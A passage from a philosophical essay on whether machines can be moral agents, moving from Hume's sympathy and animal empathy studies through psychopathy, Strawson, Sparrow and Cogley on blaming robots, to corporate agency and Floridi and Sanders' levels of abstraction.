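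A critic can further object that the system would be indifferent to its own success, so the success would not be good for it. The paper calls this paternalistic and argues that if an agent can state, defend and revise its aims, philosophers should not tell it that those aims cannot be good for it. But paternalism means overruling someone's view of her own good, and the critic doubts that there is anyone to overrule, so the paper's reply assumes part of what it needs to prove.

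Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also appeal to Rawls's aim of neutrality. They argue that because reasonable citizens disagree about what consciousness is and who has it, a shared conception of the person should not require consciousness. That disagreement is a good reason not to write one contested theory of consciousness into a society's rules. But granting equal standing to machines that feel nothing would be equally contested, and some citizens would reject it just as reasonably.

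Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recognise that people may resist their conclusion, and they describe four possible responses: adding a requirement of sentience to Rawls's conception, abandoning the conception, giving artificial persons the same rights and responsibilities as human ones, or counting them as persons while rethinking what persons owe one another. They tentatively prefer the last, partly because artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes one of them the same person over time. Suppose engineers copy an artificial person the day after it commits a fraud. The original and the copy both remember committing the fraud, so by Locke's test each is the culprit, although only one of them committed it.

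## Moral feeling and fitness for blame as criteria

Véliz relied on David Hume for the idea that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act well. Hume went further in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), arguing that people who felt nothing could not even tell right from wrong. If Hume was right, the hospital's dispensing robot lacks both a motive to act well and the ability to tell right from wrong.

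### Sympathy in Hume and Smith

Hume argues that reason can establish who committed a deliberate murder and why, but that none of these facts is the wrongness. He thinks people find the wrongness only when they notice their own disapproval. He compares the murder of a parent with a sapling that grows from an oak's acorn until it overshadows and kills the old tree. Nobody thinks the sapling is wicked. Hume considers the objection that a murderer chooses to kill and a sapling doesn't. He answers that the choice is only a different cause of the same relation between parent and offspring, but this is a weak answer because people usually judge an act by the choice behind it.

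He traces disapproval to sympathy, by which he means the spread of a feeling from one person to another. A woman who sees a man wince forms an idea of his pain, and the idea becomes so vivid that she feels something like the pain herself. Sympathy is stronger for friends than for strangers, so people correct for this by considering an act from a viewpoint that anyone could share.

Hume's friend Adam Smith gave imagination a larger role than Hume did. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), a spectator imagines himself in another man's situation and feels what he himself would feel there, which may not be what the other man feels. This is how we can pity a madman who is laughing. Smith thought that people approve of someone's grief or anger when it matches what they would feel in his place, and that they judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would react to it.

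In a later book, *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a man who reasons without any such feelings. Other people's happiness and misery matter less to him than the difference between two neighbouring shades of one colour. If he had to choose between the prosperity of nations and their ruin, he would be like a donkey between two blocks of wood, with no inclination towards either. He might know every effect of cruelty and still be indifferent to it.

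The robot that would plan a cure or a poisoning equally well resembles this man, but Hume's account may not exclude every machine. A robot that gave up other goals to save patients would not behave like the donkey. Hume would presumably ask whether it felt anything, but he also held that some passions, including kindness to children, are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel.

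### Monkeys and rats

Hume thought that feelings pass between animals much as they do between people, but that animals have little or no sense of virtue or vice. Psychologists have since looked for this sympathy between animals in the laboratory.

In 1964 Jules Masserman, Stanley Wechkin and William Terris reported an experiment in which they taught rhesus monkeys to pull two chains for food. They then changed the chain that gave more food so that pulling it also shocked another monkey in plain view. Two-thirds of the monkeys came to prefer the other chain, though it gave them half as much food. Of the rest, one pulled neither chain for five days and another for twelve. Monkeys were more likely to go without food if they knew the other animal or had received shocks themselves.

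The monkeys may have been trying to spare their neighbour, but they may also have disliked the sight of a struggling monkey or feared that the next shock would be theirs. That fear would explain why having been shocked before made a difference. A monkey with either of these other motives would be acting for its own sake rather than to help its neighbour.

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) gave rats a chance to help by acting, whereas the monkeys could help only by holding back. They placed a free rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was shut inside a restrainer, a small enclosure with a door that the free rat could tip open from outside. They repeated this daily for 12 days without training the rats. By the end, 23 of 30 rats, including all six females, were regularly opening the door within minutes. Only 5 of 40 did so in the control groups, where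 the restrainer was empty, held a toy rat, or was empty with a free cagemate behind a screen.

The researchers also gave each of nine rats two restrainers, one holding a cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. The rats opened both about equally quickly, and in 52% of trials the freed cagemate got some of the chocolate. The rats that had started out free ate 3.5 chips on average, compared with 4.8 when the other restrainer was empty instead of holding a cagemate.

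The rats may have opened the door because they wanted company. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the set-up so that the trapped rat could escape only into a separate arena, where the two could not meet. Nine rats kept opening the door for about a month, and they stopped when the restrainer was empty. But these rats had already spent 12 days in the original set-up, where opening the door brought the cagemate to them, so they may have continued out of habit or in the hope of contact. Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) started with rats without this history, and argued that a desire for contact explained the behaviour better than empathy did.

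Later studies have confirmed that the cagemate makes a difference, but they have not established why. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first taught rats to open the restrainer door, so that a slow start would not be mistaken for reluctance. The rats then opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than for an empty restrainer. In mice, the behaviour may have nothing to do with the trapped animal, since *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes their apparent rescues to interest in the restraining device.

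In a drug experiment that Ben-Ami Bartal and others published in 2016, rats given an anti-anxiety drug still opened a restrainer for chocolate but mostly left their cagemate inside. This result is hard to explain by curiosity about the door, and it suggests that a rat opens the door because the cagemate's plight upsets it. It does not show whom the rat is trying to help. The 2011 paper concludes only that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat".

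Human helpers are often upset too, but we don't usually take this as proof that they are selfish. A nurse who wanted only to feel better could leave the ward. The free rat could have kept to the wall, where rats usually feel safer, but it spent its time in the open beside the restrainer. However, the arena was closed, so the rat could not get away from its cagemate completely.

Rats also choose whom to help. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, found that rats freed strangers of their own strain, but freed strangers of another strain only if they had lived with one rat of that strain. Hume noticed the same partiality in human sympathy. People sometimes correct it by reflecting that a stranger's pain is as bad as a friend's, whereas the rats needed contact with the other strain.

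### Acting for a moral reason without answering for it

Suppose a rat frees its cagemate because the cagemate is suffering. The philosopher Mark Rowlands would say that the rat acts for a moral reason. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he uses the term "moral subjects" for beings that sometimes act for moral reasons but are not responsible for what they do. On his view, an emotion such as compassion is already a response to another creature's suffering and can be a moral reason by itself, so the rat doesn't need to think that suffering is bad.

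The usual objection is that a rat can't ask whether it ought to act on its compassion. The feeling merely causes it to act, as hunger does, so it isn't acting for a reason. Rowlands replies that being able to ask this question would not give the rat the control it lacks. A person's thoughts about her motives are also states of mind, and if her motives can control her, so can her thoughts about them. Watson made a similar complaint about Frankfurt's second-order volitions.

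Rowlands also imagines a man he calls Myshkin, after the kind prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin helps people all his life because their misery saddens him and their happiness delights him. These feelings reliably lead him to do good, but he never examines them and could not defend them. It would be odd to say that he had never acted for a moral reason.

Myshkin is a persuasive example, partly because readers find it hard to imagine a man who could not say why he gave his coat to a beggar. A rat is much simpler, and it may be responding to squeaks and smells that happen to accompany suffering. Even so, the proposal explains why people half believe that a dog can be kind, although it would be silly to hold it accountable for being unkind.

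If Rowlands is right, compassion alone is too broad a criterion for moral agency, because any animal that feels compassion would count as a moral agent. A moral agent must also be able to answer for what it does. Rowlands accepts this requirement and denies that animals are moral agents.

### The sow of Savigny

Medieval courts sometimes treated animals as though they could answer for their acts. At Savigny in Burgundy in 1457, a court tried a sow for killing a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin, and sentenced her to hang by her hind legs from a tree. Her six piglets had blood on them, but nobody could prove that they had joined in. The court offered to return them to their owner if he would answer for their conduct. He refused, so the court gave them to the local noblewoman.

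The judges were careful about evidence and didn't convict the piglets merely for being at the scene. But they overlooked, or did not think important, the fact that the sow could not have known that killing a child was wrong and could not learn it from the sentence.

Smith explained why hanging a sow is an unsatisfying response to a crime. He noticed that people are briefly angry even with a stone that hurts them, but he argued that a proper object of resentment must be able to feel pain. Animals can feel pain, but a resentful person mainly wants the wrongdoer to know that he suffers because of what he did, and to repent of it. Hanging the sow did not achieve this, because she felt the rope without connecting it with what she had done to the boy.

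So people can go through every step of blaming a creature that doesn't understand blame, and we learn little about the creature from their willingness to do it. The same is true of machines. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) argues that conditions are right for the public to want AI systems formally punished, but that desire would not make the systems fit for punishment.

### Psychopaths

Clinicians use the term "psychopath" for people who combine callousness and a lack of remorse with traits such as impulsiveness and habitual manipulation. Unlike animals, psychopaths can repeat the rules and usually know how a court will judge them. But if Hume is right that moral judgment grows out of sympathy, they should have trouble making moral judgments.

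The psychologist James Blair tested this in 1995 by comparing ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He told them stories in which a schoolchild either caused harm or damage, for example by hitting another child, or broke a convention, for example by talking in class. Blair asked how serious each act was, why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that talking would then be fine but hitting would not. The other offenders drew this distinction, but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths also mentioned the victim's welfare less often.

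Blair had predicted that psychopaths would treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules, but they made the opposite error and treated talking in class as wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they were trying to show how well they had learned the rules, as someone hoping for release might. If so, the test measured their wish to impress him rather than what they could understand.

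Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a test in 2012 that gave inmates less reason to call everything wrong. They gave it to 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. Each had to pick out the acts on a list that would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and was told how many such acts there were. An offender who called every act immoral would get half the answers wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did, though IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

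Semler and others treat the ability to tell moral rules from conventions as a minimum for having moral concepts, and most of these offenders could do it, whatever their capacity for remorse. But the task shows only that they can classify acts as other people do. Hume could say that a psychopath borrows the distinction from those people, as Rodogno's blind woman borrows the word "red", and would never have drawn it on his own.

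Even if Hume is right about this, it is doubtful that the psychopath should be excused. A man cheats a widow out of her savings, knows that everyone considers this wrong, takes care to hide it, and feels nothing. If moral agency requires moral feeling, his callousness excuses him, although it is what most people would hold against him. A defender of the criterion can answer that the man never chose to be callous. But as the cases of Ernie and Professor Plum showed, nobody chooses the character they start with, so that answer threatens to excuse everyone.

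### Autism

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that moral agency does not depend on empathy. She accepted the view, then common among psychologists, that autistic people and psychopaths both have impaired empathy. Yet many autistic people, unlike psychopaths, care a great deal about fairness and about doing their duty. They may work out by patient reasoning what other people understand immediately, and then act on it conscientiously. Kennett concluded, as Kant had, that a concern to act on reasons is what makes someone a moral agent. Kant described a man whose grief has extinguished all his sympathy, but who still helps others because he ought to.

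Her argument depends on a claim about autistic people that is at best half true. Psychologists now distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what someone else feels, from affective empathy, being moved by it. Isabel Dziobek and colleagues (2008) showed photographs of people in emotional situations to 17 adults with Asperger syndrome, a form of autism, and to 18 other adults. The autistic adults were worse at identifying the emotions but reported as much concern for the people in the pictures. Psychopaths tend to have the opposite pattern, and may recognize a victim's fear very well without being troubled by it.

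Many autistic people find it hard to tell that a friend is upset but are distressed when they find out, so it is wrong to say that autistic people simply lack empathy. The sociologist Damian Milton has pointed out that non-autistic people often misread autistic people too.

This correction weakens Kennett's case against Hume. If the conscientious autistic adult does feel for others, he doesn't lack sympathy, and Hume can accept him as a moral agent. The philosopher Victoria McGeer suggested that he might be moved by another kind of feeling, a strong attachment to order, which would also make him less purely Kantian than Kennett thought. Kennett's example still counts against the narrower criterion that a moral agent must sense other people's feelings quickly and without effort. That criterion would exclude many people who are plainly moral agents, and better ones than the charming swindler.

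This means that a machine is not disqualified as a moral agent if it has to work out by slow inference that a patient is in pain. It is still in doubt whether anything in the machine corresponds to caring about that pain.

### Resentment and responsibility

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought the debate about responsibility had paid too little attention to how people respond to one another. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) he described "reactive attitudes", such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show us. If someone treads on your hand, it hurts just as much whether they did it by accident or on purpose, but you resent it only if they acted from malice or contempt.

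Strawson noticed that people give up resentment for two kinds of reason. They may learn that the person meant no ill will, because he slipped or somebody pushed him. They would still resent him if he did the same thing deliberately. Or they may learn that he is a small child or is severely deranged. Then they tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. They may be fond or afraid of him, but they don't argue with him as an equal. Strawson doubted that people could take this attitude towards everybody, all the time, merely because they had come to believe a theory such as determinism.

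Almost everyone takes the objective attitude towards the dispensing robot. After the fatal overdose, the staff would switch it off and call an engineer. Some might swear at it, but they would not expect it to apologize.

Attracting resentment is not enough to make someone responsible. If it were, the court at Savigny could have made the sow responsible by resenting her. Resentment is better understood as a demand that the other person show us some regard, which makes sense only if that person could understand the demand and act on it. This excludes the sow and the two-year-old, however people feel about them, and would admit a machine that could do both.

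In *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), Watson separates attributability from accountability, a distinction that helps with psychopaths. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses what he values, so it is fair to judge him by it. If a man abandons his friends to advance his career, we can call him disloyal whether or not anyone is entitled to punish him. Someone is accountable if others may fairly make demands of him and impose some penalty when he fails to meet them. Since penalties can be unfair, accountability requires that he had a reasonable chance to comply.

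Watson later argued that psychopaths are responsible only in the sense of attributability. The swindler's cruelty is truly his, but he may not be a fair target for moral demands if he cannot see why other people's interests should count. This explains why people have conflicting reactions to him. It doesn't settle the matter, because the studies by Blair and Aharoni suggest that the evidence for this inability is weak, and a man may also be unwilling to consider other people's interests rather than unable to see why they count.

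### Sparrow's argument from punishment

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that accountability rules out machines, at least for the foreseeable future. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an airborne weapon that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, he would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for trial in the pilot's place:

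- The programmers, who may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrongly. The more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control it, and blaming them becomes like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commanding officer, whose orders influenced the weapon but did not determine what it did.
- The machine itself.

Sparrow argues that to hold the machine responsible is to consider it a proper object of blame and therefore of punishment. Someone could dock any wages it had, lock it up or destroy it, but he holds that none of this is punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that matters morally. If it turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation, which nobody feels about a neglected gearbox.

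Sparrow compares such weapons with child soldiers. A ten-year-old boy with a rifle makes his own decisions, so his commander doesn't fully control him, but he doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment. If he shoots a villager, there may be nobody who is properly responsible for the death. Sparrow thinks that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong. Building machines that could suffer wouldn't help either, because an army that sent them to war would be risking beings who mattered as much as its soldiers.

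The comparison is apt, but it reveals a gap in the argument. Child soldiers are exempt from blame because they don't grasp the moral significance of what they do, even though they can suffer terribly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of responsibility require that a person helped to cause the outcome, could know and consider the consequences, and was free to act otherwise. None of these three conditions involves suffering. Sparrow needs a further reason to think that a being that met all three would escape blame because it couldn't suffer.

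### Blame without suffering

Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, replies that a robot could deserve blame without being able to suffer. He imagines a future military robot that can learn, form and revise its own goals, and respond to moral criticism. It would have what he calls machine guilt, a state that represents that an act was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and causes the robot to revise its view of similar acts. Human guilt has the same functions but also hurts, and Cogley supposes that engineers could build machine guilt without the pain.

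He holds that someone deserves blame when blaming them can serve its proper purposes. One purpose is to judge that an act was wrong, and a robot can do something wrong. Another is to get the wrongdoer to admit it, and a robot that understood the criticism, acknowledged its fault and changed would be a suitable target for that as well.

Cogley concedes that punishment, strictly speaking, must harm someone. But he thinks disabling or destroying the robot could express condemnation and serve many of the purposes of punishment. If people inflict pain on offenders only because pain is needed to reform them, the robot's ability to reform without it is an advantage. If they simply enjoy hurting wrongdoers, he thinks their desire is at fault, not the robot.

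This reply works for anyone who values punishment for its results, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks a murderer deserves to suffer over what he has done, even if he will never kill again and nobody else will hear of it. On that view, painless guilt lacks the suffering he deserves. Himma likewise thought it irrational to punish a being that cannot feel shame, though Behdadi and Munthe doubt that holding wrongdoers responsible depends on experience.

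Cogley's account could also count too many machines as fit for blame. When a user tells an email filter that it has wrongly blocked a message, the filter records the error and treats similar messages differently. It could easily print an apology too, but nobody thinks it morally deserved the complaint. Cogley can reply that the filter represents messages only as unwanted, whereas his robot would represent an attack on surrendering soldiers as wrong. That is the right distinction, but it makes the robot's fitness for blame depend on whether it understands wrongness. Machine guilt would be a sign of that understanding only if the robot revised its view for the right reasons, and not merely to avoid making its commanders angry.

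He describes his robots as having moral abilities in one domain without full moral agency. This is reasonable for a robot that can tell soldiers from civilians but has no concept of a promise. Yet if the robot acts for moral reasons on the battlefield, and can be responsible there, it meets the definition of a moral agent within those limits.

### Penalties that an engineer can switch off

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that an AI system cannot be a moral agent because its aversion to penalties can be removed. Their argument does not rely on pain or consciousness. Government offices keep officials honest partly through rewards and penalties, so anyone who takes part in such a system must respond to penalties reliably. People do, because their aversion to losing their liberty or rank is permanent and built in.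 Engineers can easily design an AI system to respond to incentives or to stop responding, and an operator or attacker could delete the memory on which its aversion depends.

A machine needn't feel fear to respond to a penalty. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a scheme of legal liability for AI agents, points out that such agents pursue goals in complex ways, and it uses words like "want" only to describe how they behave. A penalty that blocked an agent's goal might well change what the agent did. But this doesn't answer Schmitz and Bryson, who object that someone can replace the goal.

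Schmitz and Bryson still infer too much about what a machine is now from what could later be done to it. A surgeon could destroy the part of a man's brain that makes him dread prison, but he is a moral agent until she does. Similarly, a robot may be responsive to blame now even if engineers could one day remove that responsiveness. Schmitz and Bryson might answer that brain surgery is rare and difficult, whereas changing a program is routine. That difference does affect how far anyone can rely on the robot, but it would shrink if the engineers locked the relevant part of the design. Schmitz and Bryson would still object to giving such a robot a place in government, because people can hold one another in check only while they have roughly similar power and motives.

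Responding to penalties is a poor test of moral agency. A dog responds to them but isn't a moral agent, while a woman who would go to prison rather than inform on her neighbours hardly responds to them and is a particularly good one. Schmitz and Bryson exclude the dog by also requiring an ability to understand and negotiate responsibilities, but the woman's case shows that penalties matter most for people whose principles are not enough to keep them honest.

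The argument is much better as advice to institutions. Suppose the hospital fined its dispensing robot for each error, in a currency the robot was programmed to seek, and the fines worked so well that the hospital dismissed its pharmacists. A technician who wanted to clear a backlog of prescriptions faster could then reprogram the robot to stop seeking the currency. The fines would no longer protect anyone, and the people to blame for the next overdose would be the technician and whoever had let the patients' safety depend on a setting.

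## Criteria that need no inner experience

Courts fine companies as well as people, although a company can't dread a fine or be jailed. People also say that a company lied to its customers, or ought to clean up the river it poisoned, and they often mean the company itself and not just its directors. If they are right, something can be a moral agent without having any experiences of its own. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what such an agent needs instead, and most of these accounts would count some machines as moral agents.

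### How a company decides

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the American philosopher Peter French argued that a being can be morally responsible if it acts intentionally, and that companies do so through an internal decision structure. An organisational chart sets out who holds which post and who reports to whom. Recognition rules, usually part of company policy, determine when a decision counts as the company's own.

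French's example is the oil company Gulf joining a uranium cartel. Junior staff write reports, the reports go up the chain of command, and three executives vote to join. The recognition rules make the vote Gulf's decision and not just the act of three people, much as the rules of football make it a goal when somebody kicks a ball between two posts. Each executive may have a private reason for his vote, even a bribe. Gulf's reason comes from company policy, such as raising profits, so the company can act for a reason that none of the executives has.

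Critics complained that real companies often ignore their organization charts. Suppose a factory manager hides a report that one of the firm's heaters has burned several children. Company policy forbids hiding reports, so on French's account the company seems to have hidden nothing. French could answer that a company's habits are part of its structure, along with its written rules. If managers routinely hide such reports, then hiding them is company practice. This answer seems right, though it makes a company's structure harder to identify.

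The philosopher John Danley objected more fundamentally that only beings with minds can intend anything. French explains how people come to attribute a decision to a company, but an audience attributes jokes to a ventriloquist's dummy in much the same way.

### A court that disagrees with its judges

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group's judgments sometimes contradict those of its members. They count anything as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its representations to achieve those goals. A group can do this only if its judgments are consistent. A board that resolved to build a factory and also to spend no money could not carry out both resolutions.

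Taking a majority vote on everything does not make a group's judgments fit together. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004) illustrate the difficulty, which they had earlier named the doctrinal paradox, with a dispute over a contract. Suppose a customer sues a firm before three judges. By law, the firm is liable if the contract was valid and the firm broke it, and not otherwise. The judges hold these opinions:

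| | Was the contract valid? | Did the firm break it? | Is the firm liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Judge Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

Each judge's opinions are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the judges vote only on liability, the firm wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the two issues and then apply the law, they find that the contract was valid and that the firm broke it, so the firm must pay. The court then reaches a judgment that most of its members reject. Kornhauser and Sager point out that the two procedures usually give the same result, but the court has to choose between them when they differ.

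If the law also requires that the customer lost money, and each judge doubts a different one of the three requirements, every requirement still passes by two votes to one. The court therefore finds the firm liable, although all three judges think it isn't.

Suppose a voting rule accepts any consistent opinions the members may have, gives every member equal weight, and decides each question in the same way from the pattern of votes on that question. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no such rule can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like the judges'. Groups usually avoid the problem by voting on some questions and deriving the other answers from the results, even if most members disagree with those answers.

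For a group agent to be responsible, List and Pettit also require that it face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge its options morally in the light of the evidence, and have control over which option it takes. A company that has an ethics committee and can act on its advice could meet all three conditions. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that such a group's responsibility does not reduce to that of its members, and that recognising it can help when the members' own shares of blame do not account for all of the harm.

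In 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have shut the doors was asleep, and an officer assumed he had shut them. Managers had earlier turned down requests for a warning light on the bridge. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed because the law required a guilty individual at the top.

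### The minds inside the group

One can object that the court has no thoughts beyond those of its judges. Reaching a judgment requires someone to read the contract, weigh the evidence and understand what a promise is, and only the judges do this.

List and Pettit reply that the judges' opinions alone do not determine the court's. Two courts whose judges hold identical opinions could still reach opposite findings if one court votes on each issue and the other votes directly on the outcome. Explaining a finding therefore requires knowing how the court works as well as what its judges think.

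A critic can include the procedure in the explanation and still mention only people, since people chose the procedure and follow it. People can also manipulate its result by voting against their beliefs. If Judge Brown foresees that the court will find the firm liable, she can vote that the contract was invalid, although she believes it was valid. Two judges then reject the contract, and the firm wins, as she thinks it should. The court's finding therefore seems to result from what individuals want and how cleverly they vote.

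The reply refutes the claim that "the court found the firm liable" is merely short for "most of the judges thought it was", but it gives less support to the view that machines can be moral agents. Although a company feels nothing as a whole, it consists of people who do, and it has only their understanding of right and wrong to draw on. Someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness could therefore count companies as moral agents, because their members are conscious, and still exclude the hospital's dispensing robot.

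List (2021) nevertheless thinks that companies and AI systems are alike in important ways. Both pursue goals without being human, and both can do a great deal of good or harm. He tentatively concludes that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. He treats consciousness as relevant to the separate question of whether such systems could one day have a stronger moral status.

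### The intentional stance

Comparing companies with machines is easier if we can attribute beliefs and goals to them without first finding out whether they feel anything. Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. A chess player takes it when she assumes that her computer opponent wants to win, instead of predicting its moves from its program or the physics of its circuits. Dennett held that if people can predict something's behaviour reliably and extensively in this way, it really has beliefs and desires, because having them consists in being predictable in this way. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its weight. A company qualifies because a rival can often foresee its price cuts without knowing who sits on its board. Many machines also qualify, although a chess computer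 that wants to win still has no view on whether cheating is wrong.

### Levels of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) try to describe moral agents by what an observer can see, without appealing to beliefs or desires. They begin by pointing out that the description depends on which features the observer records.

In one of their examples, three people discuss something without naming it. A collector says that it has an anti-theft device and has had one owner. A mechanic says that the engine isn't the original and that the leather is worn. An economist mentions its fuel consumption and the price of spare parts. They are probably discussing a car, but each attends to different features. An observable is a feature together with the values it can take, such as "number of previous owners: 0, 1, 2 and so on". A level of abstraction is a finite set of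 one or more observables. The collector, the mechanic and the economist describe the same car at three levels of abstraction.

Some descriptions are still better than others. Floridi and Sanders think people can compare levels by, for example, how informative they are or how well they explain the facts. They insist only that people state their level before arguing about whether something is an agent.

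An agent, in their sense, must satisfy three conditions at the chosen level:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without anything outside prompting the change.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

The difference between changing state and changing rules is easier to see in symbols. Let *s* be the system's present state, *i* the input from its surroundings, and *f* the rule that gives its next state, so that

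*next state* = *f*(*s*, *i*).

The system is interactive if the input *i* affects its state *s* and the system affects its surroundings in return. It is autonomous if *s* can change without *i*, as the state of a ticking clock does. This is a much weaker sense of autonomy than Kant's. The system is adaptable if experience can replace its rule *f* with a different one.

An ordinary thermostat is interactive because it reads the temperature and switches a heater on or off. It isn't autonomous, since it changes only when the temperature does, and it isn't adaptable, since it always follows the same rule. Now take a spam filter that learns from its owner's corrections and reorganises its records overnight, when no mail is arriving. It receives messages and moves some to a junk folder, it changes state by itself, and each correction can alter how it sorts later messages. At this level the filter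 is an agent, and so is a person:

| | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learning spam filter, program hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning spam filter, program and memory visible | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Person, as others ordinarily see her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Floridi and Sanders explain why one filter appears twice in the table with different results by using the example of Menace, a machine that the British researcher Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it might have to move, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. For each move, someone takes a bead at random from the box for the current position. After enough games, Menace never loses, because the operator adjusts its beads after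 each game. He removes the beads it played if it lost, doubles each of them if it drew, and replaces each with four if it won.

Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent but cannot see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it is adaptable and therefore an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that the operator has followed the same instructions throughout, and that only the number of beads has changed. In symbols, call the contents of the boxes *m*. If *m* is hidden, the rule *f* seems to change from game to game. If *m* is visible, it is simply part of the state, and one fixed rule *F* covers everything:

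(*next s*, *next m*) = *F*(*s*, *m*, *i*).

At this level Menace has no rule left to change, so it is not adaptable and not an agent.

### H and W

Floridi and Sanders next describe two hospital agents, H and W. Both record a patient's condition, adjust the temperature of her room, and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a machine, but Floridi and Sanders do not say which. They argue that readers who cannot tell the two apart at this level should count both as moral agents.

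Under their principle, an action is morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent is a moral agent if it can perform such actions. H's deadly treatment and W's cure both qualify.

They also propose a way to grade moral agents. A threshold function, *T*, combines the observables into a single value, and people choose a tolerance, *t*, for that value. The agent is morally good if *T* ≤ *t* at all times and morally evil if any of its actions raises *T* above *t*. For the spam filter, *T* might be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. If its owner will tolerate 1%, a filter that never exceeds 0.8% is good, and one that reaches 1.2% is evil. For an advanced thermostat that monitored patients and revised its own methods, *T* could be the difference between how well the patients are and how well they wish to be.

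The formula works as quality control but is a poor theory of good and evil. A nurse who murdered patients but kept within the ward's expected death rate would pass, and a kind nurse would fail if more patients than expected happened to die in one month. Floridi and Sanders could add an observable for what each nurse was trying to do, but they hoped to leave intentions out. They accept that people can only partly quantify the thresholds for human beings, and usually settle them by some sort of consensus.

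Floridi and Sanders expect readers to object that a machine has no goals, no intentional states and no freedom. They reply that adding goals to the list of observables won't separate the human H from the machine W, because both can have them. They reject a test of intentional states as impossible to check. They think a machine is free enough if it could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because it was informed, autonomous and adaptable. Kant would have objected that a turnspit with a learning program is free in this sense too. Floridi and Sanders do not try to refute this objection, because they think the dispute about determinism is endless and their criterion does not depend on it.

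### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders take the objection from responsibility more seriously than other objections to machine moral agency. They agree that it would be ridiculous to blame software, but they distinguish accountability from responsibility, which critics often treat as one idea. An agent is accountable for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. It is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states, so that it deserves praise or blame.

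Here "accountable" means only that the agent was the source of some good or evil. The agent need not explain anything, and nothing need happen to it afterwards. Elsewhere the word usually means that someone must explain what they did, and Watson used "accountability" to mean that others can fairly make demands of someone.

Floridi and Sanders illustrate the distinction with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother despite doing his best to avoid both. He was the source of these evils but was not to blame for them. They also mention search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds a child under the snow has done something good, and its handler rightly praises it, even though the dog treats the search as a game. Similarly, parents tell a small child that she has behaved badly before she is old enough to be responsible.

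Floridi and Sanders conclude that moral criticism is useful even where nobody deserves blame. When a program does harm, people can repair it, cut it off from the network, or delete it. These steps correspond respectively to the mild rebuke, imprisonment and execution of human wrongdoers, though repairing a program is not a punishment. Floridi and Sanders accuse their critics of a "juridical fallacy", the assumption that all talk of right and wrong must be about whom to put on trial.

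It is useful, particularly for engineers, to remember that an investigator can ask which component caused a patient's death without deciding that anyone was wicked. But she can also ask this without calling the component a moral agent. Similarly, people deal with a source of harm when they raise a river's banks, but they don't consider the river a moral agent.

The dispensing robot shows how heavily accountability depends on adaptability. As first described, the robot follows fixed rules, so it is not an agent in this sense and is not accountable for the fatal overdose. If its makers had added a component that learned from past doses, it could have made the same mistake about pounds and kilograms and been accountable. Floridi and Sanders could say that learning makes the robot more the source of its actions, because its makers can no longer trace every error to their own instructions. That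 answer is reasonable if the error came from something the robot learned, but not if its makers had forgotten to check the units.

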